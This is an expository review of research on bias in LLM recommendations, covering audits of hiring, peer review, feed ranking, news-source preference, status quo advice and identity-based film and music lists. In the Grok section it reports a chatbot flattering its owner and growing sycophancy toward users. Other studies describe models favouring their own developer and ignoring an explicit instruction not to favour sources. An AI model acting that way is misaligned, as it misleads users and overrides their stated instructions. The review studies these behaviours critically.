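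When a model names people from memory, there is no list of candidates to randomise, so researchers need another standard for who should appear. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used citation counts and expert judgement to select 50 important scholars and 50 important papers in each of four fields (machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing). They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 to name 50 scholars and 50 papers in each field, and repeated the requests at three times of day.

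The scholars the models named did not differ significantly from those on the list in gender, race or country. Most scholars in both groups were men. All three models named a somewhat higher share of scholars from developing countries than the list contained, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Matching the list is a weaker standard than equal treatment. Citations partly determined who was on it, and Tian and colleagues point to research showing that women's work receives less recognition than men's. A model that reproduces the list therefore reproduces any unfairness in how scholars cite one another. Lists of 50 are also too short to reveal modest differences. If men made up 80% of one list, they would have to make up about 94% of another for the difference to be significant on a standard test. The results on race are even less certain, because the researchers used software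 to infer race from names, and different programs often gave conflicting results.

Accuracy was the more obvious problem. Only 20% of Claude's suggestions counted as correct, compared with 15% of GPT-4o's and 3% of GLM-4's. The papers the models named were generally newer than those on the list and had fewer citations on average. The citation gap is hard to avoid, because the researchers chose the listed papers partly for their high citation counts.

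### The same paper from a different university

A scholar's university can influence a model more than their name does. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prestige over merit* by asking GPT-4o-mini to review ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, changing only the author's name and university. They used 40 invented names and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university from each of their states. The model acted as a journal editor in some prompts and as a specialist reviewer in others. GPT-4o-mini could initially identify who wrote six of the papers, so the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

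Papers from the less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer, which is less than one point on a score of 80. The reviewer also rejected these papers more often, by about half a percentage point, but this difference was barely significant and was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Gender and race made even less difference on their own, changing scores by at most 0.3%. But a less prestigious university hurt women more than men. The gap between women and men widened by 0.6% in the reviewer's scores and by 1.6 percentage points in its recommendations to reject. Both results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

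Most of the audit's 402,500 responses came from repeating the same prompts 50 times, and they cover only ten papers, four universities and one model. The two prestigious universities are also much more famous than the other two, so the model may have preferred familiar names, as it might with brands. Including a highly selective but little-known institution would help separate prestige from familiarity.

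Howell and colleagues argue that the university provided no information about the papers' content, because the papers were identical. This argument is strongest for a mathematical proof, which a reviewer can check in full. It is weaker for an experiment, because the reviewer can't check things such as how carefully the laboratory collected its data, and a defender of the model might say that a good university is evidence of that care. The researchers recommend removing names and universities before giving a paper to a model, which would prevent the bias but also discard any useful information those details provide.

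A selective journal had already accepted all ten papers, so few of them were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker submissions, which would fit the large effect of authority cues in Tang and colleagues' paper-review test.

### Job candidates with different names

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them matching job applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this method to test 14 models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real American job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models saw one candidate at a time and decided, yes or no, whether the employer should invite that person to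 a phone interview. A second test compared male and female names.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered yes for candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black names. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it favoured the White candidate 953 times and the Black candidate 443 times. It also favoured men over women by 1.92 percentage points.

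None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, even after correction for the number of tests. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps was not significant after the correction. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or gender.

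These effects are much smaller than those of the fake endorsements in Tang and colleagues' hiring test, but they could still affect many people when an employer screens thousands of applications. The models also never had to choose between the two candidates, and two people who would both get a yes might not fare equally when there is room for only one. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newer models, so those results may not apply to an employer who leaves it on.

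Other studies find that models often favour women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the models tested, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. This is a relative difference, so it isn't directly comparable with the gaps above. If a model hired 10% of the men, it would hire about 11.4% of the women, a gap of 1.4 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a larger test by Rozado, covering 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women.

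### Why the direction differs between studies

One explanation is that developers have changed how they train their models. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced discrimination found in its training text, that later training overcorrected for it, and that newer methods are moving models towards neutrality. This explanation would also fit the physician audit, where the models favoured women and most minority groups. But the hiring study included only one model from 2023, and the researchers did not compare any model before and after the training they think caused the change.

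Training can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can favour different groups in different tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points in the hiring study, but in the peer-review audit it gave Black authors slightly lower scores than White authors for the same papers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), the model's salary estimates for men averaged $899 more than those for women with the same work history, education and skills.

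The salary study covered 2,484 résumés and five models. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations, the models gave men higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This may be because estimating a salary partly means predicting what employers will pay. Men earn more on average, so a model could reproduce the pay gap while trying to be accurate. A model trained to avoid discrimination may be more careful when deciding whom to interview, because that is a judgement about what an employer should do.

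A second experiment by Howell and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write CVs for the invented authors in their peer-review audit. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. The real figures for American academics are 53.7% and 40.8%, so the model exaggerated an existing gap. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, scored men's and women's papers almost equally. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tasks used different models.

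The results also depend on how researchers signal identity. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, while Keita and colleagues' main experiment also changed the candidate's title, pronouns and description. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues tested the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. A male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in four of eight cases, but the descriptions typical of men raised it in all eight. Part of the salary gap may therefore reflect the kind of work described, since technical leads may well earn more than people managers.

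Surrounding text can also matter. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding realistic details to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. An audit with a short, artificial prompt could therefore miss a bias that appears when an employer uses the same model.

Howell and colleagues suggest that training has reduced bias by gender and race but has not targeted bias towards famous universities. The audit did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because many developers would see a preference for a Harvard author as good judgement.

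None of these studies covers the whole path from a user's request to a recommendation. The physician, hiring and peer-review audits show how a model treats people it has been told about, but not whom it would name unprompted. Little-known doctors may have the same trouble getting onto the list as small brands do. The study of scholars tests recommendations from memory, but it can't hold merit equal. Researchers could cover the whole path by letting a model search an artificial directory of doctors, with names assigned at random, and recording whom it shortlists as well as whom it recommends.

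### Grok and Elon Musk

A model can also favour a particular person. In November 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept ranking Musk above other people. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history's greatest human*, Grok wrote that Musk would beat the former heavyweight champion Mike Tyson in a fight. It also wrote that Musk had better "holistic fitness" than the basketball player LeBron James, because Musk worked 80 to 100 hours a week.

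Some of the questions were requests for a recommendation. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* describes one about whether an American football team should have drafted Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Musk in 1998. Grok chose Musk "without hesitation". Manning became one of the most successful quarterbacks in the sport's history, and Musk has never been a professional player, so Grok clearly chose a worse option over a better one.

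Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to make a model misbehave. Such prompting could explain some of the answers, and people were more likely to share the ridiculous ones, so the posts don't show how often Grok favoured Musk. But asking a model to choose between three named people is not really adversarial, and Grok still ranked Musk's intelligence among the top ten minds in history after he gave his explanation.

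Flattery of users doesn't explain the pattern well either. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that Grok 4.1, released days earlier, scored 0.19 to 0.23 on xAI's sycophancy measure, up from 0.07 for Grok 4. The measure tracks how readily the model agrees with users who are wrong. This tendency could make Grok easier to lead into praising Musk, but it doesn't explain why Grok would choose Musk when the user had expressed no view.

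A model may also favour its developer because of what it has been told about its identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google when the prompt told it that it was ChatGPT, and Google over OpenAI when the prompt told it that it was Gemini. The effect extended to its ratings of job candidates. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini slightly higher.

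The results for chief executives were more mixed. Even when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman, though less strongly than when it was told it was Gemini. Lehr and colleagues did not test Grok, and the effects they found were much milder than Grok choosing Musk to play quarterback, so Grok's knowledge of who made it is unlikely to fully explain that choice.

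Outsiders could have narrowed down the cause by asking the same version of Grok each question many times, with and without xAI's standing instructions, and replacing Musk with another technology executive in half the trials. If a preference for Musk remained without the instructions, it would more likely have come from Grok's training.

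## Favouring certain ideas, sources and styles

LLMs also choose between pieces of writing, and may favour a topic, a newspaper or a prose style. Social networks increasingly use them for this. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* that X has begun using Grok to help rank posts and that Bluesky has introduced AI tools for building a personal feed. These preferences are harder to judge than a preference for famous product brands, because an editor is supposed to prefer some writing to other writing.

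### Which posts reach the feed

Pagan and colleagues examined whether and why LLMs give some groups of authors more attention than others. They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people on X who had told a survey company their age, gender, race, politics and five other characteristics. Most earlier studies inferred these details from the posts or profiles, which is circular if the wording that reveals an author's age also affects how the LLM ranks the post.

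The researchers sorted the posts by date into 100 pools of 100, then had GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose ten from each pool. They worded the request in six ways. One was "Rank these posts", and the others asked for posts that were popular, engaging, informative, interesting to a general audience or likely to start a debate.

The researchers also varied how much information they gave the models, using five levels. At the first level, the models had only the post's text, so any preference had to come from the writing. The next three levels added account figures (such as the author's follower count), the post's likes and retweets, or both. The last level also included the author's survey answers. Every model ranked the same pools at every level, so the researchers could see how each kind of information changed the rankings.

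When the models received only the text of the posts and the plain request, posts about news and social issues were 27.6 percentage points more common among the recommended posts than among the rest. Such posts made up about a third of the collection, so they accounted for roughly 60% of the recommended posts and 32% of the others. The models also preferred longer posts and a more negative or opinionated tone, and they tended not to recommend posts that mentioned another user.

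These preferences affected whose posts were recommended. Authors aged 65 and over wrote a share of posts that was 3.5 percentage points higher among those recommended than among the rest, while the share from authors aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. The share was also 3.8 points higher for left-leaning authors and 2.6 points higher for right-leaning authors, but 4.9 points lower for centrists.

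A model that prefers certain topics can favour older authors even without information about their age. News and social issues account for 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. If a model chose by topic alone, with preferences as strong as these models showed under the plain request, it would recommend about 8% of the youngest group's posts and 11.5% of the oldest group's.

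### What remains after controlling for content

To find out how much of the difference between groups came from content, the researchers fitted a choice model similar to the one in the backpack example. They first estimated the effect of the author's characteristics alone, then added the post's topic, length, tone and other measured features. Of the 78 effects that were significant at first, 25 were no longer significant and three changed direction. The median effect shrank by 32.8%. All three models still favoured left-leaning authors and authors aged 65 and over.

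The remaining effects don't prove that the models were responding to identity. The software sorted posts into only 18 topics, so a local flood and a presidential debate could both count as "news and social concern". If a model favoured posts about one of them, and some groups wrote about it more than others did, the result would look like a preference for those groups.

The models might also recognise a group from its writing. When the researchers asked them to guess authors' characteristics from single posts, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly declined. Claude guessed the author's race correctly 79% of the time, but a program that always answered "White" would have done equally well. These results are only weak evidence against recognition, because a model could respond to a way of writing without being able to identify who writes that way.

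Likes and retweets had a clearer effect. When the models could see them, recommended posts averaged 7.8 likes, up from 2.8, and their authors averaged about 116,000 followers, up from about 57,000. A few huge accounts dominate the follower averages, since the median author had 133 followers. Most of the differences between groups also grew, although older authors lost part of their advantage.

Adding the survey answers changed little. Hiding authors' identities would therefore not give every group equal visibility, because most of the difference arises before a model sees who the authors are. Identity may still matter outside this test. A label giving an author's race, income and religion beside each post is unusual, and a model trained to avoid discrimination might ignore it. In more natural settings, names affected the choice of doctors and job candidates.

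### Whether a taste for news is a fault

It is hard to call these leanings preference bias because each request ended with an instruction to rank the posts from most to least relevant, without specifying for whom. Putting news above diary entries is a reasonable editorial choice for someone who asks for informative posts, but the same ranking would push down the posts that someone who uses X to keep up with friends wants to see.

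Ranking posts by likes raises a similar problem. A model that picks posts with many likes is following instructions if the user asked for engaging posts, but if the user asked only for a ranking, the model itself has chosen popularity as the standard. Posts that are already popular then get more attention, whether or not the reader would enjoy them.

The wording of the request also affected which authors benefited. Men had almost no advantage when the request was for popular or engaging posts, but an 11.5-point advantage when it was for posts that would start a debate. A platform might request such posts to make its feed livelier without realising that it would also show more posts by men.

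### Political leaning in two audits

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit by the same four researchers, used the same six requests with posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The models received only the text of the posts. The researchers compared the recommended posts with the whole pool to see which preferences the wording of the request could change.

Some preferences changed greatly depending on what the models were asked for. They chose posts that were more toxic than average when asked for engaging ones, and less toxic when asked for informative ones. On X, news made up a larger share of the recommended posts than of the pool, by 42 percentage points, when the models looked for debate, but a smaller share, by 9 points, when they looked for popular posts.

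A preference for polarised posts was more persistent. It appeared under almost every request, including the plain one, and the researchers found it to be the strongest bias overall. It may largely reflect the preference for news. The average polarisation score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, close to the share of posts that were news (45%, 78% and 82%). The same classifier supplied the scores and the topics, so the two measures may overlap heavily.

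The political results for X differ between the two studies. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each group's share of the recommendations when the models received only the text.

| Author's politics | Earlier audit | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Left | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Centre | Not measured | −4.9 |
| Right | −4.2 | +2.6 |

In the earlier audit by Pagan and colleagues, the left's advantage varied with the request. It was 16.7 points when the models looked for debate and 14.4 points under the plain request, but it disappeared when they looked for popular posts. When they looked for engaging posts, right-leaning authors gained 3.6 points. Pagan and colleagues concluded that the left's advantage largely persisted whatever the request, which understates this variation.

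The studies probably disagree partly because of how the researchers identified authors' politics. In the earlier audit, two small LLMs inferred each author's politics from their profile and posts, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed. This works best for people who write openly about politics. Almost everyone else fell into the "unknown" group, which made up 36.6% of the pool, so the audit could not detect a disadvantage for centrists. It also covered only 279 authors on X, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results.

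The studies also disagree about authors on the right, whose politics should be easier to identify. Asking for informative posts lowered their share by 12.4 points in the earlier audit but raised it by more than 5 points in the later one. The two studies used different posts and different versions of Gemini, and either difference could have affected the results. Both studies found an average advantage for left-leaning authors, but only one found a penalty for right-leaning authors.

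Neither study measured whether the favoured posts were more accurate or better argued, so neither can show how much of the left's advantage is unjustified. The harm to the user also depends on the request. A lopsided selection would poorly serve someone who wants to follow the debate over a tax bill, because they need to see the main positions, but someone who wants the post with the best evidence doesn't need political balance.

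### The same story from a different outlet

A stronger test of bias keeps the content the same and changes only its source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 12 LLMs. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model two news stories with the same meaning, attributed each to a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers from different journals and conferences, and with products from different online shops. They controlled for the order of the options.

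Several models consistently favoured certain sources, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones. The larger models generally had stronger preferences than the smaller ones.

Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Others were harder to defend. For papers on computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation. GPT-4.1-Nano apparently didn't connect the Associated Press's fact-checking service with its handle on X, since it preferred the service 80% of the time when shown its name but only 53% when shown the handle.

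How often a source appears in training text doesn't fully explain these rankings. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared more often than CNN and the BBC, but it ranked low and they ranked high. By contrast, the popularity judgements that Mozafari and colleagues studied closely followed frequency. Models may have learned what people say about an outlet as well as how often they mention it.

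Preferring a source in these experiments can be reasonable. When two stories say the same thing and the model is asked about journalistic standards, the outlet's name is the only evidence left to use. A reader usually can't check whether a reporter verified a quotation, so the outlet's record is useful. The preference becomes a problem when it outweighs differences in the articles themselves.

### When the label outweighs the article

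Khan and colleagues tested this with real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that puts articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. Each model chose one of three articles about the same event. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some trials and swapped them in others, so an article from a right-leaning outlet might carry the name of a left-leaning one.

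Swapping the outlet names on articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they selected articles from right-leaning outlets when these were labelled with a left-leaning or centrist name. An audit that looked only at the models' final choices could therefore mistake a preference for certain outlets for a preference for certain political views.

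The researchers also told the models not to favour any source, but this did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Favouring a source despite this instruction is the study's clearest conflict with a user's need, because the user has said that the outlet's name should not count. Without the instruction, preferring an outlet with a strong record of accuracy could be good editorial judgement, but the experiment doesn't show that the models' preferences match the outlets' records.

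Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. The comparison with news isn't exact, because few of the sellers were well known, so the model had a weaker preference for particular names to overcome.

Khan and colleagues point out that source preferences can help people find reliable information but can also hide useful sources. They don't take a position on whether such preferences are desirable in general. They also warn that someone could exploit these preferences by imitating a respected source's name or web address.

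### Advice to leave things as they are

A model can also favour existing conditions over change, a preference called status quo bias. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada tested chatbots for this bias. Wynes suggests in the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

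ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the policy experiment, which used 24 scenarios where climate policy conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

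The researchers varied the cost in each scenario from 1% to 100%, one point at a time. They presented every version twice, first as a proposal and then as a policy already in force, which gave 4,800 prompts for each of six models. On average, the models advised going ahead with about 70% of existing policies and 34% of proposals. Differences between the models accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

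*How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) gives the difference as "7.5 times more likely", but 70% is only about twice 34%. The 7.5 is an odds ratio. The two averages alone give a ratio of about 4.5, so the published figure probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios.

The effect might not be entirely a preference for the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which LLMs favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. The models also had a yes–no bias: their choices depended on whether the question made an option a "yes" or a "no". In the turbine example, a model that tended to answer "no" would reject both the new pause and its repeal. The researchers used two phrasings of each scenario, which may have reduced this problem.

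Some caution about change is reasonable because repealing a policy takes time, people may have planned around it, and somebody presumably had a reason for introducing it. Wynes says that favouring the status quo may be very good for things such as proven medical advice. But if the staffer wants to know whether protecting the birds is worth the lost energy, the effects on birds and energy are the same in both versions. A good answer would weigh them the same way and consider the drawbacks of changing the policy separately.

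Researchers could test this defence by telling the models that the existing policy began last week and could be reversed without expense or disruption. If the models still kept it, concern about disruption could not explain their choice.

The evidence of status quo bias is weaker outside policy. About 40% of the recipes the chatbots suggested were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of their home heating suggestions were heat pumps. The researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in either case. For cars, the chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric vehicle when the user's old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. It might also reflect the user's needs, since someone who owns an electric car may have a charger at home and be happy with the car.

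Chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where the cars sell very well, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. This could reflect old training text as well as a preference for the familiar, because much of that text predates the growth in sales. Outdated advice can be just as harmful as biased advice to a driver whose needs an electric car would meet.

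### Preferring text written by an LLM

A model's choice can also depend on who wrote the description of an option. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description written by a person, and the researchers had LLMs write another. They then asked five LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose which product, paper or film to recommend, presenting each pair twice with the order reversed.

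For products, GPT-4 first turned the human description into a list of facts with no promotional language. The LLMs wrote their descriptions from this list, without access to the original wording. For papers, the LLMs wrote a new abstract from the full text, and the researchers asked them to match the length of the original. Without that limit, the new abstracts were two to three times as long, which could have affected the results because reward models favour wordy answers.

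A preference for the LLM's version could simply mean it was better written. As a check, 13 research assistants chose between the same kinds of descriptions without knowing who wrote them. The table shows how often LLMs and people chose the item with the LLM's description.

| Item and writer | LLMs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
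| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

LLMs' and people's preferences differed most for products, where people usually preferred the human description. Laurito and colleagues treat people's choices as a plausible upper limit on how much of the LLMs' preference comes from better writing. By that standard, better writing might explain much of the LLMs' preference for GPT-4's film summaries, but not their preference for its product descriptions.

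The human comparison is preliminary. Only six people judged each type of item, and they were not actual shoppers or researchers looking for papers. The film test is less controlled because the LLMs wrote their summaries from only the title and year, and could have included appealing details that the human summary left out. The models are also old now, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

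A more recent result suggests that the effect may be small in ordinary shopping. When Monaco and colleagues rewrote product pages without changing the facts, the models' rankings barely changed. Their pages described different products, whereas Laurito and colleagues paired two descriptions of the same product, so little except the writing differed. A preference for LLM prose may therefore work mainly as a tiebreaker, as brand names did in Chu and Hou's skincare tests.

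Because both descriptions were of the same item, the experiment can provide evidence of harm only to suppliers. A shop owner who writes her own descriptions could lose sales to an equally good rival who uses a chatbot. Laurito and colleagues warn that sellers might have to pay for LLM writing to compete, which they compare to a tax.

The same problem arises in hiring. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study in which LLMs preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or by other models. After the researchers controlled for content quality, the measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. This preference conflicts with what employers need, because they can learn almost nothing about how well a candidate would do the job from the candidate's choice of chatbot. Even an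 employer with good reason to care about prose, such as one hiring a copywriter, would learn little from a résumé that a chatbot wrote.

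## Assumptions about who the user is

A recommendation depends on what the model assumes about the user as well as how it judges the options. Someone who asks only for a good film reveals almost nothing about their taste, so the model relies on expectations from its training text. Any hint about the user's age, sex, nationality or income can change those expectations.

Guessing a user's preferences from a group they belong to is sometimes reasonable. Suppose 55% of a group prefers romances and 45% prefers action films. If a model knows only that the user belongs to this group, a romance is the better guess. But a model that always makes the better guess exaggerates a modest difference in taste, because it recommends romances to everyone in the group, including the 45% who prefer action films.

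The standard of equal treatment extends naturally to users. If *g* is the user's group, then once the model knows the user's need *u*, the group should make no further difference:

P(recommended | *q*, *u*, *g*) = P(recommended | *q*, *u*).

While the need is partly unknown, the group can be a legitimate clue, but its influence should shrink as the user says more.

Models also pick up clues that users don't know they are giving. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In many conversations, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks or hobbies stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the group the model had assigned the user to. All three models made assumptions about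 the user, particularly about gender and race. Some assumptions persisted even when the user had begun by stating a different identity. For example, one model took a man for a woman when he discussed clothing design.

### Comparing lists with and without an identity

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how these assumptions affect recommendations. In *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, they applied a benchmark called FaiRLLM to the ChatGPT of the time. They asked it for 20 titles on behalf of "a fan" of a famous singer or film director, then repeated the request with one detail about the fan added, such as a religion or a nationality. They used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight kinds of detail.

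FaiRLLM measures how similar each new list is to the neutral one. The simplest of its three similarity measures is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of titles the two lists share divided by the number of distinct titles across both. Here is an invented example with lists of 20 titles.

| Detail in the request | Titles shared with the neutral list | Different titles across both lists | Similarity |
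|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 16 | 24 | 0.667 |
| Middle-aged | 15 | 25 | 0.600 |
| Old | 12 | 28 | 0.429 |

Two measures then summarise how much the similarity varies between groups. The first is the range, or the highest similarity minus the lowest:

SNSR = 0.667 − 0.429 = 0.238.

The second takes each group's distance from the average similarity (0.565 here), squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

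SNSV = √[(0.102² + 0.035² + 0.137²) / 3] = 0.100.

The V stands for variance, but the square root makes the measure a standard deviation. FaiRLLM treats a higher number on either measure as more unfair.

ChatGPT's film recommendations varied most by country, with similarities to the neutral list ranging from 0.380 to 0.573, or roughly 11 to 15 shared titles out of 20. Its song recommendations varied much less. Their widest range was 0.055, for religion, which is less than one title. When requests gave the user's continent, the lists for African fans were among the furthest from the neutral one, and this pattern persisted when the researchers misspelled "African" or wrote the requests in Chinese.

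These measures can miss large changes because they compare only how far each group's list moves. Suppose a model replaces half the neutral titles with action films for a boy and with romances for a girl. Both lists are equally similar to the neutral one, so the range is zero. Similarly, describing a fan's physique changed about six of the 20 film titles, but the range was only 0.0075 because each description changed the list by about the same amount. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) addresses direction by testing whether adding one sentence about identity moves a list towards the items typical of that group.

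### Whether a different list is a worse one

FaiRLLM also assumes that a list close to the neutral one is better, although the neutral list is a guess about an unspecified person. A Nigerian film fan whose list differs from the neutral one might be getting better recommendations. *Unveiling Bias in Fairness Evaluations of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of work on music and film recommendations, found that most evaluations overlooked personalisation in this way.

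Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) make this objection in *CFaiRLLM* and propose comparing the lists with what each user actually likes. In one of their illustrations, adding the user's sex changes most of the list, but the new films suit the user about as well as the old ones. FaiRLLM would count this change as unfair, but CFaiRLLM would not. In another, adding both age and sex harms the user by removing both of the films they liked, even though the list stays close to the neutral one.

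To test this on real tastes, the researchers took 150 users from a dataset of film ratings and 150 from a dataset of listening records. They built each user's profile from earlier choices and kept later ones hidden. They then repeated FaiRLLM's comparison, but counted only the recommended items that were among the user's hidden choices.

Deldjoo and Di Noia report that this made the disparities between groups 3 to 10 times smaller, but their detailed results don't support such a general claim. The table shows the standard deviation for films, using profiles built from each user's ten top-rated films. The percentages are this standard deviation divided by the average similarity.

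| Detail added | Whole lists | Only films the user liked |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.0318 (5%) | 0.0076 (13%) |
| Age | 0.0370 (6%) | 0.0179 (26%) |
| Both | 0.0501 (9%) | 0.0305 (47%) |

The disparities are 1.6 to 4.2 times smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the average, because the similarities are about nine times smaller. The similarities fell because most recommended films were not among the user's hidden choices. When the profiles used randomly chosen films, the disparity by sex grew even in absolute terms, from 0.0005 to 0.0105. With both details added, the 150 users fall into six groups averaging 25 people, so a few users could have a large effect.

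CFaiRLLM's measure doesn't fully fix the problem the paper raises either. If the neutral list contains one film the user likes and the list produced with the user's identity revealed contains a different film they like, the similarity is zero even though both lists are equally good. Counting the liked films in each list would test more directly whether revealing an identity makes the recommendations worse.

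GPT-3.5's lists differed less noticeably between groups than GPT-4o mini's when researchers compared whole lists, but GPT-4o mini was generally fairer when they counted only items the users liked. A model can therefore look fair because its lists are stable, even if they serve some groups badly. Adding both age and sex usually produced larger disparities than adding either alone, and disparities were generally larger for music than for films.

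### What a model recommends to a stranger

FaiRLLM's requests named a favourite singer or director, which gives the model a good clue about taste. Andre, Roy and colleagues (2025) removed that clue in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, where "cold start" means that the recommender has no record of what the user likes. The researchers gave small open models a catalogue of 500 films, songs or universities and asked them to choose 20 for a user described in a word or two, or not at all.

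Google's Gemma 3 4B filled 35.0% of its film list with action films when the prompt gave no information about the user. The share was 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl", or about eight films compared with three. The gap was smaller for "a male" and "a female", at 32.0% and 18.0%, so the wording mattered as well as the gender. The neutral list was much closer to the male lists than to the female ones. Girls would count as the disadvantaged group by FaiRLLM's standard, but the result also suggests that the model treats a film fan of unstated gender more like a boy than a girl.

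The default user also appeared to be Western. When the user wasn't described, the larger Gemma 3 12B chose films from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand 91.3% of the time, close to the 94.0% it chose for "an American". The share fell to 48.0% for a Chinese user and 22.0% for a Japanese user, but it was 85.3% for a Muslim user and 96.0% for an African user. The catalogue came from highly rated films, which may have been mostly Western, so the 91.3% alone doesn't show a preference. The figure for African users is harder to justify, because a model adapting to their likely tastes should not have chosen more Western films for them than for Americans.

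Andre and colleagues then told Gemma 3 12B that the user was an "action movie fan". The lists for many groups moved closer to the neutral list, with an especially large change for girls. Equal treatment requires this, since a stated taste should replace a guess based on gender. In Monaco and colleagues' audit, a short description of the buyer had a similar, modest effect on the preference for popular brands. But some of the convergence in the film lists is almost automatic, because action films are a smaller part of the catalogue. The researchers also didn't check whether the new lists suited anyone better.

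Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to identity. The 4B model's lists of films and songs changed less than those of the 1B and 12B versions. Andre and colleagues suggest that the smallest model performed the task poorly, while the largest followed the description of the user too closely.

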